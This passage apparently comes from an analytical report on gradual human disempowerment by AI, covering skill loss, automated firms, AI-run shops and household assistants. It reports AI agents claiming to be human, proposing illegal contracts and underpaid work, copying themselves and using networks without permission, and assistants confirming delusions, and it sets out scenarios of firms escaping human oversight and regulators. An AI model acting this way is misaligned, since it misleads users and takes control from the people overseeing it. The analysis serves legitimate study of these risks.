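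The evidence of harm is better for people who are practising or still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, people worked through a dozen fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped more of them than people who had worked alone throughout, who solved 74 per cent.

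The experiment's design probably caused part of that gap. The researchers excluded people who could not solve simple problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent for people who had used AI against 77 per cent for those who had not. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who had worked without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. The participants also had little at stake, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

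Cheaper help may encourage the riskier kind of use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people in a logic-puzzle experiment asked a simulated assistant for help more often when requests cost less. Those who asked for help also did worse after it was removed. This may be because weaker players asked more often, but the result is also consistent with convenience reducing practice.

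The losses in these experiments appeared within a single session, and people might soon have recovered. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other differences between them could explain some of this. The same paper describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI and then did worse without it. An AI tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm.

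These results suggest that a new generation is more likely to fail to learn a skill than experienced workers are to suddenly forget one. The loss also seems to depend partly on how people build and use the tools.

The evidence is clearer that experienced workers dislike going back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to compare how quickly software developers finished tasks with and without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held some tasks back from the study because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

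METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the slower method. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and could still program. In this report's terms, they relied on AI for convenience but were not dependent on it, because they could have gone back without losing their livelihood, though it would have taken more time and patience.

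Switching AI off for longer would be a better test, but few researchers have tried it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes earlier research on programmers during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but that research covered only the immediate aftermath. Short interruptions like these can show what people miss, but not whether a firm would survive without AI after its experienced staff had retired.

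### Power grids, markets and society's brakes

One objection is that people already depend on power grids, and grids don't control them. A city might not survive a month without electricity, but engineers understand how the grid works, regulators can change its prices, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulators. In 1970, Darrach described America's dependence on computers as "by now irreversible." People have since come to rely on computers far more, but for most of that time the computers followed rules that people had written.

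This objection shows that dependence alone does not put people under a machine's control. They must also lose the ability to change its decisions. In the worked example, the country might be safe after ten years if its citizens could still tell the machines what to produce and check that they had produced it. The citizens could no longer switch everything off, but they could correct one decision at a time. Kaczynski's argument therefore depends on his claim that the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and the evidence on lost skills does not establish that claim.

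Markets are a harder case than grids. No one directs a market as an engineer directs a power station, and markets determine who gets food and housing. Almost nobody could live outside them, so people already live with a system they cannot switch off and only partly understand. But markets still depend on people as workers and customers, and governments can tax and regulate market activity. Machine-run markets would remain as safe only if those protections survived.

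Joy's critics thought he had overlooked society's ability to steer technology. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the future by extending a technical trend. In 1940 a physicist promised household nuclear power within his generation, and as late as 1974 experts expected 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. About 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote, because costs, protests and regulation had slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and activists resisted them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other crops.

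Brown and Duguid also argued that slow institutions can be useful as brakes, and that societies can invent new ones. They noted that the United States responded to rapid industrial change in the early twentieth century with antitrust laws and many new civic associations. People could do something similar with AI. A hospital could schedule regular days without it, and a school could choose a tutor that gives hints. If such measures kept enough people in practice, the fallback in the worked example would stay at 80 or above.

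This is a good reply to anyone who thinks drift is inevitable, but Brown and Duguid were mainly answering another of Joy's fears, that robots and engineered organisms would copy themselves out of control. When they discuss computer viruses, they reassure readers that people can ultimately disconnect from a network "or simply shut down". Kaczynski argues that people may depend on machines too much to do this. In a note, Brown and Duguid admit that rich societies have become "remarkably dependent" on computer networks, but add that a threat to the networks is not a threat to humanity's existence.

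They also thought that software agents would complement people because they lacked judgement and could barely hold a conversation. That was reasonable in 2001, but agents now converse fluently and take on many jobs that call for judgement. Their historical examples also relied on existing alternatives. Consumers could reject modified crops because farmers still grew ordinary ones, and countries could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal and gas. With AI, the alternative would often be people who still know how to do the work, so a society that wanted to be able to turn away from AI would have to keep training them even when machines already did the job better.

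## How machines could come to run firms

Somebody has to pay to keep people in practice at running things without machines, and a firm that pays may lose business to one that doesn't. This competition could lead firms to automate routine tasks first, then the work of middle managers and the chief executive. Machines could eventually take over the roles of investors and customers too.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines machines gradually replacing the people involved in a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. One customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that improves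 battery designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software. An automated venture capital fund replaces the shareholders. Eventually the company has no customers like the mother, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials.

Alexander thinks the replacements inside the company make sense for anyone who wants profit. They give people less say in the business, but human owners still collect the money. Replacing the owners and customers is a bigger change, because the batteries then no longer have to benefit anyone outside the network of automated companies.

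### Tasks and middle management

Large companies have mostly started by using AI for individual tasks. For a working group at MIT, Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) studied more than twenty large companies in health care and life sciences; retail; manufacturing; and finance, insurance and real estate. To learn how jobs were changing, which AI projects lasted and what new skills people needed, the researchers interviewed the people who built AI tools and the managers and workers who used them.

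They found that workers were doing less of the work themselves and supervising more of it. An insurer wanted its field agents to check an AI-prepared summary instead of searching through manuals. A drug company hoped to cut the time it needed for an approval application from about six months to three or four by having AI draft what its experts would probably have written. Someone who knew the subject would still have to check the draft. Some companies deliberately limited what AI could do. One used a language model to sort customers' questions but had a simpler program send fixed answers, because it could not predict what the model would write.

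Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs. Agents arrived near the end of their research, and they considered the ones they saw a modest step beyond older office automation. But they studied established firms with large workforces, which change slowly. They point out that new companies that organise work in a completely different way might bring a bigger change, and the argument from competition is mainly about such companies.

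In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the study alongside the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors. As the article notes, the workplace evidence is much narrower than the paper's scenario. Armstrong and Shah did not measure workers' bargaining power or count the decisions that machines made. Their findings are equally consistent with the early stage of gradual disempowerment and with a future in which people continue to supervise machines permanently.

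Supervision keeps people in control only if they do it well. EconoTimes also reports on a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks, which help keep airport security screeners alert. But these checks take time, and a company under pressure might drop them.

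### Why one firm could not stop alone

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines technology companies selling a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions. Middle managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle conflicts, so they let it do nearly all of their job. Firms that hold back fall behind, and the software spreads upwards, in some firms as far as the chief executive. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, because they can agree on deals faster than people can. This network, which Critch calls the "production web", eventually needs nothing from any company outside it.

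Meanwhile, people enjoy plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms do harm. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the firms for too many basic needs to stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

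Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. It ends the same way each time, because competition rewards whoever takes the next step towards automation. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade just one of them, and he thinks the same may be true of firms.

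How quickly a cautious firm would fall behind depends on how much its caution slows its growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size. At one, people review the important decisions, and it grows by 10 per cent a year. The other skips the review and grows by 13 per cent. After *t* years, the reviewed firm's share of their combined size is 1.10^*t* / (1.10^*t* + 1.13^*t*). The table also shows what happens if the unreviewed firm grows by 30 per cent.

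| Years | Reviewed firm's share if its rival grows 13% a year | Reviewed firm's share if its rival grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 47% | 30% |
| 10 | 43% | 16% |
| 20 | 37% | 3% |

The reviewed firm would take about 82 years to shrink to a tenth of the total against the slower rival, and about 13 years against the faster one. A society has time to notice and respond to the slower change, but might not for the faster one.

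In both cases, the reviewed firm grows to nearly seven times its original size in 20 years. It loses influence relative to its rival but does not go broke. Real competition could be harsher, since a larger rival might cut prices or outbid the reviewed firm for materials.

Review can also leave a firm larger than a rival that skips it. If skipping review let through one mistake every ten years that destroyed a quarter of the firm, the rival growing at 13 per cent would end the decade slightly smaller than the reviewed firm. A rival growing at 30 per cent could make the same mistake and still end up four times as large. So the argument is strongest where machines make few serious errors and people slow them down greatly. The delay would matter more as agents got faster. An hour's wait for a person's approval matters far more when suppliers settle terms in seconds than when a wholesaler changes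 its prices once a week.

A law could require both firms to have people review their decisions, so that neither would lose ground to the other. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand more detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract those firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or fall behind. Critch does not think this is inevitable. He notes that industries have sometimes competed to raise their safety standards, and he wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

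His story also assumes that the firms don't simply do what their shareholders want. He describes their true objectives as opaque products of training, which amount only loosely to "maximizing production". If the fastest firms did what their shareholders wanted, they could outcompete every rival and still spend the proceeds on people. Competition therefore explains fairly well why people would stop making a firm's decisions, but much less well why the firm would stop benefiting anyone.

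### What happens when AI runs a business

Competition can remove human managers only if machines are good at managing. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop in San Francisco, first tested this with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. It then worked with the AI company Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic put a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of stock and prices. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

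*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claudius lost money at first. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a stock list showing what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a losing week. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius could meet the prices and delivery times it quoted.

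Anthropic also installed an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights Cash and Claudius chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash added little independent judgement. A company that used one model for both its managers and its board could have the same problem.

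The agents were also easy to fool and made legal mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius mistook the vote for an election to the job and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. People had to correct these mistakes, stock the shelves and approve every purchase Claudius made, so the shop was a long way from an automated firm.

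The customers in the office were trying to trick Claudius, which made its job harder than an ordinary shopkeeper's. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further and manipulated a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending machine had led to stores and cafés within a year. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a competent start, in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then bought 3,000 rubber gloves,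 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was on setup, so the early loss did not prove much. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

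Andon Labs blamed the strange orders on Mona's limited memory, because once a past order dropped out of the text that the model could process, Mona could no longer take it into account. A better stock list might fix this, as it helped to do for Claudius. Attracting enough customers is harder, and many human café owners also fail at it.

Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop, had a similar lapse. In August it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

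According to Slashdot, the shop was losing money in September. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses might be worth it as publicity, and they are little evidence of whether an owner who needed the income would keep Luna on. Neither the shop nor the café had a matching human-run business for comparison, so nobody knows how much a person would have lost on the same premises.

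Newer models have not yet solved the problem. On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a web browser and a way to take payments. The agents could not send sales pitches to strangers, and they had to sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little.

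Three days is little time to find customers, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. Still, these results count against the claim that competition is about to remove chief executives. At present, a firm that handed all its decisions to an agent would be more likely to fail than to outgrow its rivals. The weaker claim, that firms will automate one job at a time and keep the parts that work, does not require an agent that can run a whole café.

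Some owners may soon try more than that. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform the 15 businesses ran on, and is inviting people to let AI run their businesses (유, 2026, *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집*). These owners' results would be more informative than those of a shop set up for publicity, because the owners would be risking their own money.

### Companies that trade only with each other

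Even a very good AI chief executive would normally answer to shareholders and sell to people. Alexander wondered whether an economy could lose both its shareholders and its human customers. He imagines one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. By trading their products with each other, the two could keep growing until they had filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted.

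He then gives a good reply to his own example. The first companies have to sell to people, because there is nobody else to sell to. Later companies can sell to those companies, but the demand still ultimately comes from people. Similarly, one company may own another, which owns a third, but a person put up the money for the first. A rich person could pay to set up the steel loop but would have no reason to, so it would have to arise by accident.

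Alexander mentions an accident in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. This was harmless because no one had to buy the book. He worries more about long supply chains, in which each company might serve the next one slightly badly. If each company in a chain of a hundred met 98 per cent of the next one's needs, and the errors multiplied, the chain would meet only about 13 per cent of what people wanted. Real customers correct many such errors by complaining and changing suppliers, but that correction would be weaker if machines did all the buying.

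Alexander did not expect his scenario to come true, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive suddenly, before anyone could build an economy around it. But if AI improved gradually, he thought people would end up with something like the ascended economy.

### Moravec's taxes and built-in laws

More than twenty years earlier, in *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected people to benefit from fully automated companies. He thought taxes would be the companies' biggest expense by the middle of this century, and that they would have to earn the money to pay them mostly from human customers. Basic goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so the companies would have to keep inventing things that people wanted. The taxes would fund a pension for everyone, at rates set by human voters.

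These taxes would make a loop like Alexander's much harder to sustain. Two companies that paid each other in steel and robots would have no money to pay their taxes, and the state could shut them down. Critch's production web avoids this constraint by switching to digital currencies that leave regulators no useful record of its trades. Moravec's system therefore works only if governments can see what companies earn and make them pay. He also recognised that companies would leave communities that taxed them too heavily, though he expected those communities to learn moderation.

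Moravec also wanted to build the law into the companies' software. Powerful programs would plan what a company could do, while much simpler modules set which results it should seek or avoid. These modules might contain all of corporate law, including protections for human rights and rules against monopoly. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might sometimes interpret the law creatively, so people would need time to get the rules right.

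He proposed "police" clauses for companies that went wrong anyway. These would require law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw by refusing to serve it or, if necessary, by using force. Other clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors.

Alexander doubts that rules could restrain companies much more intelligent than their regulators. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that reduce their profits, and usually find them. Moravec hoped to avoid this problem by building obedience into a company's goals. But somebody would then have to turn human rights law into goals for a machine, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The police clauses also assume that most companies are sound, but if many companies ran on the same model, a fault that made one an outlaw might also affect the companies policing it.

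The onion contract offers a little support for Moravec. When an employee told Seymour Cash about the law, Cash cancelled the deal and apologised. The agents had not tried to evade the law, and ignorance is easier to correct than a wish to cheat. But they had almost nothing to gain from the contract, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would behave with billions at stake.

People might lose control even of companies that obeyed every law. Moravec expected companies to study human psychology in ever greater detail to win customers, and to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But he also relied on choosy customers to decide which companies survived. If companies could shape those choices, customers would have much less power over the companies than their spending suggests.

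### Whether an AI can own or control a company

An AI system cannot currently own a company in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person, but it could more easily control one. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be human, yet a human director can approve whatever an AI system recommends. The rule ensures that a person can be held responsible for the company's decisions, even if an AI system is in effect making them.

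Other kinds of company need even less human involvement. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which an algorithm can govern. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could create a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's instructions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. The program would in effect control a company that could own property and sign contracts. A court might not accept this, since business law commonly dissolves a company that loses its last member.

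A business might also operate without legal status. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and rewards anyone who supplies it with computing power. He argues that a government could arrest the programmer but could not destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger. He probably overstates the difficulty, because a government can also fine drivers, seize cars and block apps, and most people would not risk much for a cheaper ride.

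Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want AI-run companies to operate in the open. Their opening example is a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and nobody can work out which one broke the law.

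Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI would run but people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public record would identify its owners. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate, and nothing would count as an act of the A-corp without it. The manager could give other agents narrower powers, such as permission to approve purchases of up to $100. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to do so through an A-corp.

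This would let people trace an agent's actions to a human owner and give the agents themselves a reason to obey the law. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power to pursue them, and an A-corp that caused harm could lose both in court. The paper argues that this works whether or not AI systems are conscious, as long as they respond to incentives.

Pope Leo XIV objects to legal personhood for AI in general, on the grounds that it risks obscuring human responsibility.

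Another objection is that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by collecting a growing share of the economy's wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They rely on politics to address other losses of power. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only as they built up a record of trustworthiness, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems did not all have the same goals.

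This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that denying AI legal status would keep the economy under human control, because machines can already run much of an ordinary company while its directors sign the papers. It is a less convincing reason to expect A-corps to help. An owner could close an A-corp and take its assets, but would have little reason to close a profitable one. Arbel and colleagues even suggest that such an owner might let the AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Their political remedies also assume that governments will still do what voters want once machines do most of the work.

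## How machines could come to run households

Competition explains much less about how machines could come to run households than about how they could come to run firms. A wholesaler that refuses to use AI agents may lose its customers to one that uses them, but a family can manage without an assistant, even if it spends more evenings on paperwork and perhaps pays too much for electricity. Households are more likely to come to depend on assistants through convenience, price, habit, and services designed on the assumption that everyone has one.

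### Why a household would hand things over

Few people would want to take back a chore like booking a car service once a machine had done it for them. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Google vice president Josh Woodward asked the company's assistant, Gemini, to call the two nearest dealerships about servicing his family's Honda. Gemini phoned both at once, waited on hold, and put an appointment in his calendar in less than five minutes.

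A family that has to pay for a machine's help must decide whether it is worth the money, but may never consider the question if the help is free. Gemini's task features began in May 2026 as a product for paying subscribers, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026). The subscription price was $19.99, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). In November Google made the features free in six countries, though only Americans got the phone calls.

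Machines could also come to run households more slowly, through habit. Each morning, Gemini's Daily Brief lists the user's tasks and priorities, which it draws from email, calendar and earlier chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* reports that it also suggests next steps towards long-term goals. Users can ignore the list, but a person who starts every day with it for five years may lose the habit of setting their own priorities.

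Services could then change to suit people with assistants. Woodward's assistant called two dealerships to make one booking. If every customer did the same, dealerships would get twice as many calls for the same number of cars, and people who made their own calls would wait longer. Businesses can opt out of Gemini's calls, but a busy one might instead answer them with its own AI agent and close its telephone desk. Some car parks already take payment only through an app, which is a serious nuisance for people without a smartphone.

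Households do compete for some things, such as rented flats and concert tickets. If AI assistants apply for a flat within seconds of its listing, a family that reads the listings after dinner will be too late. Such competition puts pressure on households to use assistants, much as it does on firms.

Moravec thought that even in a fully automated economy, some communities would choose to live in a comfortable imitation of an earlier period, as the Amish do. But the Amish live this way together, with their own farms and schools. A single family trying to do without the machines would have a harder time in a city that had closed its bank branches and ticket offices.

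### What assistants do in late 2026

Machines have taken on shopping faster than other household tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which accompanied the agent's launch in July 2025, included a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) advertised booking a ride home or reordering the user's last meal. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), from September, describes an agent that fills in forms, negotiates, and keeps working after its user closes the app. It can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The agent soon reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, reported that it would also place orders at shops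 that use the e-commerce platform Shopify.

Users still make the final decision. When Muse launched in Britain in November, Meta said that shoppers had to approve each purchase separately, even if they had already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This protects people against purchases they don't want, but it gives them less control over which product the agent picks, because a shopper who approves one phone charger hasn't seen the forty others that the agent passed over.

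So far, assistants mostly monitor household finances and alert users to problems. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* suggests asking the agent to review the household's invoices on the first of every month, point out price rises and draft emails cancelling subscriptions. When Woodward asked Gemini about a surprise electricity bill of $389, it went through his past statements and found that the heat pump was switching on at about four in the afternoon, when power cost the most. Newsroom America reports that users can set a hard spending limit for purchases.

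OpenAI's agents, called dots, can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants assistants to help with much more of home life. Osmonbekov (2026) describes Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, in which an agent works "24/7 on your behalf" and helps people sleep, lift weights and bake cookies with their daughters.

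Physical care is much further behind. An assistant can remind an old man to take his pills, but a person still has to help him out of the bath. In 1993 Moravec expected general-purpose robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010, first in factories and offices and later, once they were cheap enough, in some homes, perhaps with a housecleaning program included. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For chores the robot had not learned, 1X offered to have an employee guide it remotely, so buyers would be paying partly for human labor.

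*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. This is compatible with Muse's popularity, because people can download an agent to compare prices and still pay for things themselves. We can't tell from either fact how many household decisions people have handed over.

### Forster's Machine and Williamson's humanoids

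Two well-known stories imagine households that have handed nearly everything over to machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and press buttons for food, music, a bath or a conversation. Vashti, who lectures on music without leaving her room, cannot see why her son Kuno wants her to visit him in person. Kuno has built up his strength by walking, which hardly anyone else does, and finds a way to the surface.

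Years later the Machine begins to fail. The music has strange noises in it, the bathwater smells and the artificial fruit is mouldy. People first complain to a committee, then get used to each fault. The workers who tend the Machine know their own duties well, but nobody "understood the monster as a whole". When it finally stops, everyone who depends on it dies. Kuno's last hope is the few exiles who live on the surface.

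In Forster's story, an ordinary breakdown is enough to kill people who no longer know how to repair the Machine or live without it. The Machine doesn't have to be clever or want power. People also lower their standards as the service gets worse, so the complaints that might have warned them stop. This ending depends on a single system supplying everything. Families with several competing assistants could at least compare a bad one with the others.

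In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines work perfectly. Underhill sells household robots, and a new company starts offering far better ones, called humanoids, for free. Their single instruction is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They put Underhill out of business, take over his town, and then forbid any activity in which somebody might get hurt. If a person remains unhappy, they operate on his brain. Their inventor, Sledge, wanted to end war, and he protected their central computer so well against interference that he cannot change it himself.

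Williamson shows how protection can become a form of control. The humanoids do roughly what their instruction requires, and nobody can revise it. Today's commercial assistants have little reason to forbid their customers anything, and Muse asks permission before it buys a lamp. But milder control might arise without a ban. If machines drove much more safely than people, an insurer could charge human drivers so much that few people could afford to drive themselves.

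After the humanoids' brain surgery, all patients report that they are happy, so their happiness cannot show whether the arrangement is good for them. A less extreme form of this problem arose in a large study of real conversations with an AI assistant.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and one colleague worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

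The researchers wanted to measure something they could find in a single conversation, so they call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, which she would not have done on her own. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her position.

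Conversations rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other programs then grouped and summarised the results so that the researchers didn't have to read private conversations.

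| What the assistant could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

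Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. The researchers point out that even low rates produce many cases when a service is widely used. Out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort beliefs, if the service's users and model behaved like those in the study.

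Moderate cases were much more common, especially in private life. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development. Some users asked for the full text of their romantic messages, including the emojis, and asked how many hours to wait before sending them.

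The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had apparently acted against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the assistant.

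Users tended to like the risky conversations. The researchers examined a separate collection of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted a false belief were also rated above average, while those in which people had acted against their values were rated much lower. This makes sense, since people often notice when they regret an action but seldom notice that they have been misled.

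Such ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on human preferences. They use a preference model, a program that scores possible replies roughly as people would. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into a disempowering reply. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Such training may not make the problem much worse, but it probably won't fix it.

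In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise continued for months, so the new models alone cannot explain it. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have sent fewer ratings about obvious mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, making troubling conversations a larger share of rated conversations even if they were no more common.

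Another weakness of the ratings is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. The main study covers one week of one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person who slowly comes to rely on the assistant. It also uses Claude to judge Claude's own conversations. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as a match. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The large gap between private life and technical work is probably more reliable, because an error would have to affect one much more than the other to produce it.

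### Companions

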